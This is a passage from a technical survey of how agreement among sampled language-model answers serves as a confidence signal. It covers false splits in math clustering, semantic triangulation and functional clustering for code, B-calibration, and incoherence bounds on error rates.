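| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 57.6% | 62.4% |

Agreement across the redrawn charts also predicted correctness better, with an AUROC 0.06 to 0.16 higher. Changing the plotting library mattered most, while most of the other style changes had no detectable effect. Variety helps only if it changes something the errors depend on. If the model misreads a chart the same way in every style, redrawing it will produce the same wrong consensus.

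The paper also works out when high agreement would guarantee a correct vote. Let $p_c$ be the probability of the correct answer and $\beta$ the probability of the most common wrong answer. Suppose that no single wrong answer accounts for more than $1/L$ of the total probability of error. Then

$$\beta \le \frac{1-p_c}{L} \le \frac{1}{L}.$$

If a wrong answer is the most likely one, the true agreement is $\beta$, which can't exceed $1/L$. If the true agreement is above $1/L$, the most likely answer must therefore be correct. With $L = 2$, agreement above one half is enough to show this. If all the errors are identical, $L = 1$ and no level of agreement is enough.

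Measuring $L$ is difficult because it requires the correct answers. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, Khanbayov and Kurban found a median $L$ of 1.33 to 1.50, depending on the model. That would put the threshold at about 0.67 to 0.75, but half of those questions have a lower $L$ and could show agreement above the threshold on a wrong answer.

### When several answers are correct

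When a question has several correct answers, a wrong answer can win even if most samples are correct. Suppose a task has three kinds of correct program, each returning a different valid output and making up 20% of the samples, while another 30% of the samples have the same bug. A faithful check counts the three correct kinds separately because their outputs differ. The buggy program then wins with 30% agreement, although 60% of the samples are correct.

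*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested how having several acceptable answers affects confidence scores, using three versions of each of 539 questions. One version had a single correct answer, and another accepted any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Models were about equally accurate on both, but confidence scores separated right from wrong answers less well when several were acceptable. On a scale where 0 is random ordering and 1 is perfect, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429. A model that knows four valid answers and picks among them evenly has agreement of only 0.25, so it appears not to know the answer.

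The third version left out a detail needed to answer the question. Models rarely responded with a clarifying question and usually answered consistently under one interpretation, so agreement could be high even though the question had no definite answer. Most models in the study are older, but a limited test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same loss of performance.

Programming problems often have several correct answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* cites an estimate that about 30% of contest problems have no unique correct output. In one problem from CodeElo, a benchmark of contest problems, the program receives a string containing question marks and a target string. It must replace each question mark with a letter so that the target's letters appear in order, though not necessarily side by side, or report that this is impossible. For "??" and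 the target "a", both "aa" and "ab" are valid.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a correct program for this problem only 7% of the time. A plurality vote returns its most common wrong program, which has a 23% share. That program never moves on to the next letter of the target, so it reports that some solvable cases are impossible.

A check that accepts any valid output could group different correct programs together, but someone has to write it. Checking a completed string is easy here, but checking a claim that no solution exists is harder. In 73% of attempts, GPT-4o wrote the same rule, which didn't check such claims properly and accepted the most common wrong program along with the correct one.

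### Semantic triangulation

The same paper proposes *semantic triangulation*, which compares solutions to different but related tasks. If the second task needs a different algorithm, a model that makes a mistake on the first is less likely to make the matching mistake on the second. For the string problem, the method works as follows:

1. A language model writes two new tasks. The *enumeration* task is to list every valid completion for a given pattern and target. The *inverse* task is to list every target that a given completion of the pattern would satisfy.
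2. The model writes several programs for the original task and for each new one.
3. The method compares the enumeration programs with the inverse programs. If an enumerator lists "ab" as a completion of "??" for the target "a", the inverse program must list "a" as a target for "ab". The reverse must also hold, so an enumerator that leaves out a valid completion fails.
4. An enumerator that passes this comparison then checks the programs for the original task. Each output must appear in the enumerator's list.
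5. If no programs match, the method returns no answer.

On this problem, triangulation rejected the common wrong program and returned the correct one, which had only a 7% share. For tasks with one correct output, the method can skip the enumerator and compare the original program directly with an inverse. A program that squares integers returns 4 for both 2 and −2, so a correct inverse must return both values when given 4.

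The benefit comes from pairing common errors with rare ones. Suppose a model's programs are correct with probability 0.3 and contain errors A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If two independent samples match on the original task, the probability that they are correct is

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+0.4^2+0.2^2+0.1^2} = 0.30.$$

Now suppose that the correct answer is equally likely on the transformed task, but the errors corresponding to A, B and C have probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The probability that a matching pair is correct becomes

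$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.3}{0.3 \times 0.3+0.4 \times 0.1+0.2 \times 0.4+0.1 \times 0.2} = 0.39.$$

Any rearrangement of unequal error probabilities makes a match on an error less likely, because the sum of the error products is largest when each probability is multiplied by itself.

The argument depends on three conditions. The relation between the tasks must pair each behaviour on one task with exactly one on the other, and correct behaviour with correct behaviour. The new task must not be much harder than the original, and the common errors must not carry over to it. The researchers proved in Lean that their comparisons meet the first condition, but the other two depend on the model. Their proof that triangulation beats plurality voting also relies on the strong assumption that every problem has a counterpart with a different meaning for which the model produces exactly the same distribution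 of programs. Under this assumption, the proof shows that some helpful transformation exists, but it does not show that inversion is one.

The evidence for inversion is therefore experimental. The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 175 problems from LiveCodeBench and 31 from CodeElo with several correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a program that matched under triangulation was on average 16 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that passed the best alternative check. Translating the problem into Chinese gave little improvement, presumably because the model could reuse the same algorithm and repeat its mistake.

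The researchers also compared triangulation with a vote that returned an answer only when at least half the samples agreed. Among the LiveCodeBench problems that each method answered, triangulation was correct about 7 points more often (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 12.6). It was 10 points ahead on CodeElo, but with only 31 problems the difference was not statistically significant. When they removed the part of triangulation's comparison that ensured one-to-one pairing, accuracy on the answered problems fell by 16%.

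In about two thirds of triangulation's failures, it missed a correct program or returned nothing when it could have answered, usually because the model couldn't solve the transformed task. In another 17%, the same error appeared in both tasks, often because the inverse program called a solution to the original task, so the two were not really independent. The method also takes about 2.5 times as long as plurality voting and uses 4.9 times as many tokens. It is poorly suited to yes-or-no tasks, since listing every input that gives "yes" may be impossible.

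The largest cluster was wrong in 52% of model-problem pairs. But when at least one sampled program was correct, a wrong cluster was larger than every correct one in only 12% of cases. So in most of the cases where the largest cluster was wrong, no sampled program was correct. Much of the method's value may therefore come from declining to answer.

### Does agreement measure only consistency?

Chen and colleagues, who gave the Sydney example, also argue more generally that the main methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty, including semantic entropy, are forms of unsupervised clustering. Clustering can measure how tightly points group together, but not whether the groups correspond to anything real. Agreement likewise measures how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are true.

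A defender of uncertainty scores could reply that they should measure the model's preference, not whether its answer is true, and that any error is in the model rather than the score. Chen and colleagues accept this distinction but argue that people who use the scores for safety need to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers already judge the scores by that standard when they report AUROC.

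Agreement predicts correctness on many benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues argue that these average results depend mostly on easy cases, in which the model's wrong answers scatter, and can hide the confident errors that matter most. They suggest measuring how many errors a score catches while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. Agreement would do badly on this test when errors are unanimous, because it can't flag them without also flagging every unanimous correct answer.

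Agreement is still informative, although the objection is right about what it measures. How well it predicts correctness depends on the model and the questions, and researchers can measure that on questions with known answers. The correlation was positive in all 12 of Ding's comparisons, though never above 0.6. Agreement is most useful when a question has one correct answer and the model's wrong answers differ from one another, and least useful when the model is especially likely to give one particular wrong answer.

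A consensus can also be useful for deciding when to stop sampling, even if it is wrong. In a simulation on the stored responses, Ding found that stopping once a consensus had formed reduced the average from 50 samples per question to 19.8 and left the error rate at 60.3%. The remaining samples would rarely have corrected a wrong answer.

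## Calibration in mathematics

When a model strongly favours a wrong answer, agreement overstates the chance that the vote is right. False splits, which are common in mathematics, make agreement understate it.

### How false splits lower confidence

Suppose the largest true cluster holds 80% of the samples on every question in a test, and its answer is right on 80% of the questions. A faithful check gives a confidence of 0.8 each time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose that in each of these clusters, half of the samples have the answer as a fraction and half have it as a decimal. String matching splits each cluster into two, each with 40% of all samples. Both are larger than any cluster in the remaining 20%, so the vote still returns the same answer, in one notation or the other. If the grader accepts both notations, accuracy stays at 0.8 while confidence falls to 0.4. ECE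 rises from 0 to 0.4, and the Brier score doubles from 0.16 to 0.32.

A user with some graded questions could correct this by noticing that answers with a confidence of 0.4 are right 80% of the time, and reporting 0.8 instead. That doesn't work as well when only some questions have split clusters. Suppose there are 50 easy questions with a true agreement of 0.8, of which the vote gets 40 right, and 50 hard ones with a true agreement of 0.4, of which it gets 20 right. Under a faithful check, AUROC is 0.71. If string matching halves the largest cluster on the easy questions only, perhaps because their answers are fractions, all 100 questions get a confidence of 0.4. The best correction is then to report the overall accuracy, 0.6, for every question. This returns ECE to zero, but AUROC falls to 0.5, and no adjustment of the scores can recover which questions should have had higher confidence.

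### Clustering with one check and grading with another

The underconfidence in this example depends on a grader that accepts both notations. Suppose instead that the grader also compares strings, and that each reference answer uses one of the two notations. If the vote returns each notation half the time, the grader rejects half of the correct answers. The four combinations give:

| Check for clustering | Check for grading | Confidence | Measured accuracy | ECE |
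|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Value | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| String | Value | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Value | String | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| String | String | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The model's responses are the same in every row. Using different checks for confidence and accuracy makes the model look underconfident or overconfident, depending on which check is stricter. Using string matching for both makes the errors cancel, so ECE is zero even though the model's true accuracy is twice the measured confidence and accuracy. A low calibration error is therefore not evidence that the check is faithful.

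Strict grading can distort calibration measurements even when the samples are unanimous. Under the rule for MATH problems in *Auditing the Judge*, a unanimous vote for 0.5 would have a confidence of 1, but the grader would mark it wrong if the reference answer were written as a fraction.

Many graders are more lenient than that. The grader in *Entropy Regularization* (2026) normalizes the answer and the reference under two separate sets of conventions and accepts a match under either. If both fail, it compares numbers to within 10⁻⁶, then tries symbolic comparison. A study that used raw strings for voting and this kind of grader for scoring would be in the second row of the table.

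The obvious remedy is to cluster answers with the grader's own rule. This can also improve the vote. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), symbolic clustering beat voting on normalised strings by 4.67 percentage points on MATH. But a rule that accepts a match under either of two sets of conventions may not be transitive, so it may not produce well-defined clusters. This problem doesn't arise in grading, because the grader compares every answer with one reference.

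The right check also depends on the type of answer. *SAGE* (2026), a calibration method, compares exact option labels for multiple choice, normalised values for numbers and simplified expressions for algebra. For free text, it uses lists of accepted aliases or two-way entailment. Comparing exact labels prevents it from treating two similarly worded but mutually exclusive options as the same answer.

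### B-calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, make the equivalence check part of the definition of calibration. A function $B$ maps each response, given its question, to a class. For string matching the class is the normalised string, and for comparison by value it is the value. If $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $z$ to question $x$, the probability of class $k$ is

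$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z \,:\, B_x(z) = k} p(z \mid x).$$

Let $k^*$ be the most probable class. Its probability is the model's confidence, and the model is correct if the reference answer $y$ falls in the same class. The model is *B-confidence-calibrated* if, for every confidence $c$ that occurs,

$$\Pr\bigl[B_x(y) = k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*) = c\bigr] = c.$$

This is the ordinary definition of calibration, applied to the classes that $B$ creates.

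The same $B$ classifies the responses and the reference, so there is no mismatch between clustering and grading. The check can still be useless. If $B$ puts every possible response in one class, confidence and accuracy are both 1 on every question, and every model is perfectly calibrated.

A model may also be calibrated for one $B$ and not for another. In the earlier example, suppose that 50% of the samples give the leading answer as a fraction and 30% give it as a decimal, while the reference answers are always decimals. When $B$ compares values, confidence and accuracy are both still 0.8. When $B$ compares strings, the most common answer is the fraction, with a confidence of 0.5, but it never matches the reference, so accuracy is zero.

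### Why ordinary training might produce calibration

A *base model* has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word-piece in a large body of text. This training minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. The loss has no explicit term for confidence in an answer, but Nakkiran and colleagues propose that calibration appears anyway, because a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its loss.

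Suppose that whenever a model has a confidence of 0.7, it is right only 60% of the time. It could scale down the probability of every response in the top class until they add up to 0.6, and scale up all the others. On those questions, the average loss would fall by

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is B-confidence-calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence, would lower the loss.

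The rest of the argument is a conjecture with partial proofs. It assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Because the model writes one word-piece at a time, making a whole class of answers less likely means changing its probabilities from the first word-piece onwards. This requires an internal estimate of how likely the response is to end up in that class. The researchers prove that, given such estimates throughout the response, the adjustment takes little extra computation. They therefore expect calibration when a base model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the correct answer.

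This condition is plausible when a model answers directly. It usually fails for chain-of-thought on a hard problem, because the model can't predict its final answer before doing the working. The argument also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred responses instead of minimising cross-entropy. Developers often use reinforcement learning in *instruction tuning*, the later training that makes a base model follow requests.

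### Base models, instruction tuning and chain-of-thought

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, the setting at which sampling follows the model's own probabilities. Two of their four datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, are mathematical. OpenMathInstruct-2 consists mainly of competition-style problems derived from MATH. For short answers and chain-of-thought, $B$ extracted the final answer and normalised the string. When the model answered in a full sentence, a second language model extracted the answer first.

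| Model and style of response | GSM8K | OpenMathInstruct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, direct answer | Well calibrated | Well calibrated |
| Base, chain-of-thought | Underconfident | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, direct answer | Often overconfident | Often overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, chain-of-thought | Underconfident | Overconfident |

Base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones when they answered directly, although they were right much less often. Calibration also depended on the kind of instruction tuning. The researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one tuned on example responses with cross-entropy loss, and one further tuned on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Only the version trained on preferences was badly miscalibrated.

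They also tested the proposed condition directly on GSM8K. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict the final answers the model would give, without working through the problem. Calibration error was low where the add-on predicted well. Both prediction and calibration were poor for chain-of-thought, and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

Voting alone can produce the underconfidence of chain-of-thought on GSM8K, though false splits could also explain it. If 70% of the samples are right on every question and the wrong answers scatter, the vote is always right but its confidence is only 0.7. This fits what Nakkiran and colleagues saw on GSM8K, where the most common answer was nearly always correct but often had only a modest share of the samples.

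False splits are a less likely explanation because the same string normalisation left direct answers well calibrated. Grading also used this normalisation, so notation it couldn't handle would have lowered measured accuracy as well as confidence. False splits could matter more on OpenMathInstruct-2, where answers can be expressions with many equivalent forms. Clustering and grading the same responses again by value would show how much they matter.

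### Three measures on GSM8K and MathQA

Earlier work had already compared ways of turning clusters into a confidence. In *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues tested three. For $N$ samples in $|C|$ clusters, where $n_i$ is the size of the winning cluster, they are:

- **Cluster number:** $1 - |C|/N$, which is high when there are few distinct answers.
- **Cluster size:** $n_i/N$, which is agreement.
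- **Pairwise comparison:** $\prod_{j \neq i} \frac{n_i}{n_i+n_j}$, which multiplies the winner's share of the votes in a contest with each other cluster.

False splits affect these measures differently. Suppose that 12 of 16 samples give one answer and four give another:

| How string matching divides the 12 | Cluster number | Cluster size | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
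| Into 6 and 6 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Into 8 and four single answers | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Cluster number barely changes when responses are split between two notations, but it falls as much as cluster size when four responses each use a different notation.

Wang and colleagues drew 16 samples per question from Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B and their instruction-tuned versions. The results for the base Mistral-7B show how much the best measure depends on the dataset. The last row, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true.

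| Measure | GSM8K: ECE | GSM8K: Brier | MathQA: ECE | MathQA: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster number | 0.092 | 0.186 | 0.331 | 0.336 |
| Cluster size | 0.148 | 0.185 | 0.091 | 0.225 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.248 | 0.229 | 0.052 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.127 | 0.267 | 0.350 | 0.309 |

Cluster number does badly on MathQA because the questions are multiple choice. With five options, 16 samples form at most five clusters, so the measure can't fall below 0.69 even if the model is guessing. Cluster size was never the worst of the three on either dataset for this model, which makes it a reasonable default.

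GSM8K answers are mostly whole numbers and MathQA answers are option letters, so differences in notation probably caused few equivalent answers to be counted as different in either dataset. The differences in the table therefore reflect the measures more than the equivalence check. The researchers also compared five instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, including LLaMA2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and found that more accurate models generally had better Brier scores.

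### Agreement, entropy and the gap between the top two

Lyu and colleagues tested a wider range of models: LLaMA with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral-7B, three of OLMo-7B, and OpenAI's Codex, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Four of their nine datasets were mathematical word problems (ASDiv, GSM8K, MultiArith and SVAMP). They drew 40 samples per question, extracted the answers with text patterns and compared them by exact match.

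Besides agreement and the gap between the top two shares, they used a confidence based on entropy:

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log m},$$

where $m$ is the number of distinct answers. Dividing by $\log m$ keeps the measure between 0 and 1, but it also means that a false split can make the model look *more* certain. Suppose that 36 of the 40 samples give the correct answer, two give 7 and two give 7.0. String matching finds three distinct answers and a confidence of 0.64. Grouping 7 with 7.0 lowers the entropy, as merging always does, but it also lowers $m$ from three to two, and confidence drops to 0.53.

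Averaged over all the tasks, not just mathematics, the three measures (agreement, entropy and the gap) gave GPT-4 Brier scores of 0.114 to 0.119. Asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.154 at best. Agreement was the best measure for Codex and most of the open models, while entropy and the gap did slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The Brier score for agreement improved from 0.232 for the smallest LLaMA model to 0.154 for the largest. Instruction tuning made the score worse, from 0.183 to 0.216 for Mistral-7B and from 0.202 to 0.239 for OLMo-7B.

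Lyu and colleagues found that chain-of-thought improved calibration for larger models, which seems to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues. But the two studies used different metrics, and the Brier score also rewards accuracy. For example, a model that answers directly with a confidence of 0.3 and is right 30% of the time has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21. If chain-of-thought raises its confidence to 0.7 and makes it always right, its ECE rises to 0.3, but its Brier score improves to 0.09. Lyu and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which makes likely words even more likely. This tends to raise agreement and may have offset some of the underconfidence.

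### Calibration from pairs of responses

Drawing 40 samples for every question is expensive. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, showed that two responses to each of a few hundred questions can be enough to calibrate a model, without any correct answers:

1. Give each response a score, such as the average probability of its word-pieces.
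2. Generate a second response to the same question and record only whether the two answers match.
3. Fit a curve from score to matching rate that never falls as the score rises (isotonic regression).
4. For a new question, generate one response and read its confidence off the curve.

A single match or mismatch is a very noisy estimate of agreement on one question, but the noise averages out over many questions with similar scores. If responses with a score near 0.9 match a second response 70% of the time, a new response with that score gets a confidence of 0.7.

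The study covered nine reasoning models: five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, two Nemotron models, and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The mathematics questions came from GSM8K and from the easiest level of PolyMath, in eight languages.

| Source of confidence | Average ECE in mathematics |
|---|---|
| Model states its confidence | 0.135 |
| Word-piece probabilities | 0.102 |
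| The same probabilities, recalibrated from pairs | 0.045 |
| Predictor calibrated with correct answers | 0.038 |
| Agreement with 100 further samples | 0.037 |

Recalibration from pairs more than halved the error, but it did not improve the ranking of answers. It also transferred poorly between the two mathematics datasets, where its ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the original probabilities. A predictor trained on the model's internal state transferred better, with an ECE of 0.095.

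In mathematics, Zollo and colleagues used exact string equality for both agreement and grading. There could therefore be some false splits despite the low ECE in the table, though probably few because the answers are so simple. For factual questions, they used different tests for agreement and grading. Two responses agreed only if each entailed the other, but the grader accepted an answer if either it or the reference contained the other as text. Such a grader would accept "Paris, Texas" for "Paris", while the entailment test should separate them.

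ECE for agreement with 100 samples was much higher on the factual questions, at 0.144, but the mismatch may not be the main reason. The models were also much less accurate on those questions, and replacing entailment with string matching did not significantly change the method's results.

The method's confidence provably approaches the model's rate of agreement as the number of calibration questions grows, but that rate still depends on the equivalence check. In the example with two notations, a second response matches one from the largest cluster 80% of the time when answers are compared by value, but only 40% of the time when they are compared as strings.

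### Scientific arithmetic with units

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models on harder calculations, drawing ten samples per question. The models came from the GPT-OSS, Mistral, Llama, Gemma, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. On the word problems in GSM8K and SVAMP, two answers matched only if their numbers were equal. Answers in SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, have units, so a language model clustered them and took the units into account. This can avoid errors from discarding units, although the model may make its own mistakes.

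Of the four confidence measures, only agreement was well calibrated across the models and datasets. The models' stated confidences and P(True) clustered near the top of the scale whether the answer was right or wrong. The fourth measure multiplied the probabilities of individual tokens, which pushed it towards zero on any long response.

Müller and colleagues say that clustering errors, shared wrong answers and ambiguous questions could all make agreement unreliable. They conclude from the good calibration that none of these was a systematic problem. But false splits lower confidence and shared wrong answers raise it, so their effects could partly cancel out. The benchmark also included GPQA, where Ding found many errors with high agreement, but the benchmark asked models to judge each option separately, so the results aren't directly comparable.

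One of their main summary measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. A uniform split that halves every confidence leaves this correlation unchanged. This may help explain why they found good calibration with chain-of-thought when Nakkiran and colleagues often did not, although the models also differed. A calibration plot would show such a split, because accuracy would be twice the stated confidence in every bin.

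## Calibration in code

In mathematics, false splits lower confidence, but in code, weak tests more often raise it by putting programs that behave differently in one cluster. The vote then returns one program from that cluster, and that program may fail a hidden test that others in the cluster would pass.

Suppose that on every task in a benchmark, half of the samples are correct, 30% share a bug that affects only empty lists, and the other 20% have unrelated bugs. The vote returns a random program from the largest cluster. The results depend on whether the tests include an empty list:

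| Empty list in the clustering inputs? | Empty list in the grading tests? | Confidence | Measured accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.175 |
| No | No | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

Leaving the empty list out of the clustering inputs turns an underconfident vote that is always right into an overconfident one that is wrong on three tasks in eight. ECE still improves, because a confidence of 0.8 is closer to an accuracy of 0.625 than a confidence of 0.5 is to an accuracy of 1. The Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.265. In the last row, the grader also leaves out the empty list, so the overconfident vote looks underconfident.

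### Declining to answer

A system can use agreement to decide whether to return a program. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe cluster programs by their outputs on model-written inputs. Their method, functional clustering, returns a program from the largest cluster only if agreement reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise declines the task.

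They tested it on LiveCodeBench with 50 programs per problem from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o wrote the inputs. After they excluded seven problems that accept several different outputs, 212 remained:

| Rule | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Return one random sample | 35.1% |
| Always return a program from the largest cluster | 50.9% |
| Answer only above the "2% error" threshold | 36.8% |
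| Answer only above the "0% error" threshold | 15.6% |

The error rate of returned answers falls from about 65% to 2%. Voting alone, with the system always answering from the largest cluster, lowers it to 49%. The rest of the drop comes from declining to answer just over 60% of the problems. The system still solves about as many problems as a single sample would, but it gives far fewer wrong answers.

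The 2% is probably a share of all problems, although the paper describes it as a share of returned answers. The 0% threshold gives 33 correct answers, and a looser one, labelled 1%, gives 54. The looser threshold must let in at least one wrong answer, or it would have qualified as error-free. One wrong answer in 55 is 1.8%, which is above its 1% label. If the percentages refer to all 212 problems, the 2% threshold allows up to four wrong answers alongside 78 correct ones, so nearly 5% of the returned answers could be wrong, which is still a large improvement.

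Ravuri and Amarasinghe also chose the thresholds on the same problems they used to report results. Even if they had used separate problems, finding no errors in 33 answers would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%, at 95% confidence.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, but only against sampling error. If a cluster's true share is $C$, below the threshold τ, the chance that its share of $n$ samples reaches τ is at most

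$$\exp\left[-n\left(\tau\ln\frac{\tau}{C} + (1-\tau)\ln\frac{1-\tau}{1-C}\right)\right].$$

With 100 samples, a threshold of 0.5 and a true share of 0.3, this is about 0.0002. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the cluster is correct. If 80% of a model's programs share a bug, their cluster will pass a threshold of 0.5 almost every time. Weak tests can also raise $C$ by merging clusters.

No wrong answer had agreement above 0.57. This limit may be so low because each model supplied only half of the programs, so agreement above 0.5 required both models to contribute to the same cluster. Single models did less well. The researchers set a separate threshold for each model so that it solved as many problems as its individual samples did on average. From the reported figures, about 10% of GPT-4o's returned answers were then wrong, compared with 13% for GPT-4.1 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku.

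### The errors that remain

Ravuri and Amarasinghe inspected the problems on which the largest cluster was wrong. In 52 of them, the programs took a valid approach but were too slow for the time limit. In 17 they used the wrong algorithm, in 14 they overlooked a constraint, in 12 they were incomplete, and in 10 they had a one-line mistake, such as < in place of ≤.

The overlooked constraints reduced accuracy most at high agreement. Without those 14 problems, the share answered correctly at the 0% threshold rises from 15.6% to 27.3%. Removing the wrong-algorithm problems as well raises it to 43.1%. Many samples had apparently misunderstood the problem in the same way, and better tests would not eliminate this kind of wrong consensus.

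On HumanEval, four wrong programs passed the threshold, and the researchers traced all four to unclear task descriptions. One task asks whether the length of the overlap between two intervals is a prime number. The benchmark gives the interval from 2 to 3 a length of 1, but someone counting the integers in it would get 2. After the researchers added a clarifying sentence to each description, GPT-4o solved all four tasks with high agreement.

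The paper concludes that its method eliminates nearly all random bugs and leaves mostly misunderstandings. The evidence is weaker for the one-line mistakes. A weak set of inputs would miss a bug that affects only an edge case, so some of those wrong programs may have shared a cluster with correct ones. Running every program in the winning cluster on the hidden tests would show whether this happened. If some pass and others fail, the cluster contains a false merge.

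### Unanimous programs on HumanEval+

In *LLMs as a Jury*, all four models agreed on 147 of the 164 HumanEval+ tasks. The consensus program was correct on 95.2% of those tasks and on 52.9% of the other 17. Used as a confidence score, agreement was 100% on the unanimous tasks, so it overstated accuracy there by 4.8 percentage points.

A system that answered only when the models were unanimous would cut its error rate from 9.1% to 4.8%. It would avoid eight wrong programs but also withhold nine correct ones. No stricter threshold could remove the other seven wrong programs, because the models were unanimous on those too.

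Agreement had an AUROC of 0.748. Sorting the tasks only into unanimous and split would give about 0.74, so the exact number of models in agreement adds very little. The vote was 90.9% accurate, below the best single model's 93.3%, although a user might not know in advance which model is best.

On the math problems in MATH-500, the same paper found that four models agreed unanimously on 85% of the problems and were correct on 99.5% of those. Some of the gap between 99.5% and 95.2% could arise because programs are compared only on the tested inputs, while mathematical answers are compared in full. But the tasks also differ in difficulty and in how often their descriptions are unclear.

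Zhou and colleagues applied self-consistency to both mathematics and code, but they report calibration only for mathematics:

| Dataset | Accuracy of the vote | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.6% | 0.067 |
| MathOdyssey | 28.3% | 0.122 |
| OlympiadBench | 11.1% | 0.202 |
| AIME | 9.4% | 0.144 |

These figures show that agreement can be overconfident in mathematics too. On OlympiadBench, underconfidence could account for at most 0.111 of the ECE, because confidence can't fall below zero and accuracy is 11.1%. At least 0.09 must therefore come from overconfidence.

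For code, the researchers report only accuracy, on HumanEval, MBPP and the introductory problems in APPS. Even if they had measured ECE, a comparison with mathematics would not isolate the effect of the equivalence check, because the models also differ. For mathematics they used the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2-Math-Plus and compared the short answers they extracted from its output. The code results come from the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, with programs compared on 100 test cases that the same model generated. A cleaner experiment would keep the programs and the grader fixed, and measure ECE as the inputs used to cluster the programs improve.

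### What disagreement proves

In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that if two programs give different outputs on the same input, at least one is wrong. They define *incoherence*, $I$, as the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input. The error rate, $E$, is the probability that a sampled program gives a wrong output on a random input.

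Let $f(X)$ be the correct output for a random input $X$, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the two programs. They can differ only if $P_1$ is wrong, $P_2$ is wrong or both are, so

$$I = \Pr[P_1(X) \neq P_2(X)] \le \Pr[P_1(X) \neq f(X)] + \Pr[P_2(X) \neq f(X)] = 2E.$$

The error rate is therefore at least half the disagreement rate. If two programs disagree 40% of the time, a single program must be wrong at least 20% of the time.

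The same argument works when a program counts as wrong if it fails on any valid input. If the tests miss some differences between programs, the measured disagreement is lower than the true disagreement, so half the measured figure is still a valid lower bound, though a less informative one.

The ten median functions show how much less. Three are correct, so the true error rate is 0.7. In this table, two programs disagree if their output signatures differ, and each program is equally likely to be drawn:

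| Tests | Disagreement | Error is at least (half the disagreement) | Error is at least (1 − agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted lists of odd length | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Plus an unsorted list of odd length | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| Plus a sorted list of even length | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| Plus both | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.6 |

The last column uses a second bound. If a task has only one correct behaviour, all the correct programs are in one cluster, whose share can't exceed the agreement $A$, so at least $1-A$ of the programs must be wrong. This bound is never weaker than the one from disagreement. For clusters with shares $p_c$, the disagreement is $1-\sum_c p_c^2$, which is at most $1-A^2 = (1-A)(1+A)$ and therefore at most $2(1-A)$. A system with enough samples to form clusters can therefore get the guarantee from ordinary agreement. Incoherence has the advantage that a system can estimate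 it from pairs of programs, and it gives less weight to differences on rare inputs.

Neither bound can show that a program is correct. If every sample has the same bug, disagreement is zero and the error rate could be anything up to 1. Both bounds also assume that the inputs are valid and that each has only one correct output.

Valentin and colleagues say their method never produces false positives. This is true under their definitions, because they assume that a reference program gives the correct output for every input the generator can produce. But the generator mutates the benchmark's own test inputs, so it could produce inputs the task was never meant to cover. A program judged wrong on those inputs has only been shown to differ from the reference.

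### How much incoherence detects

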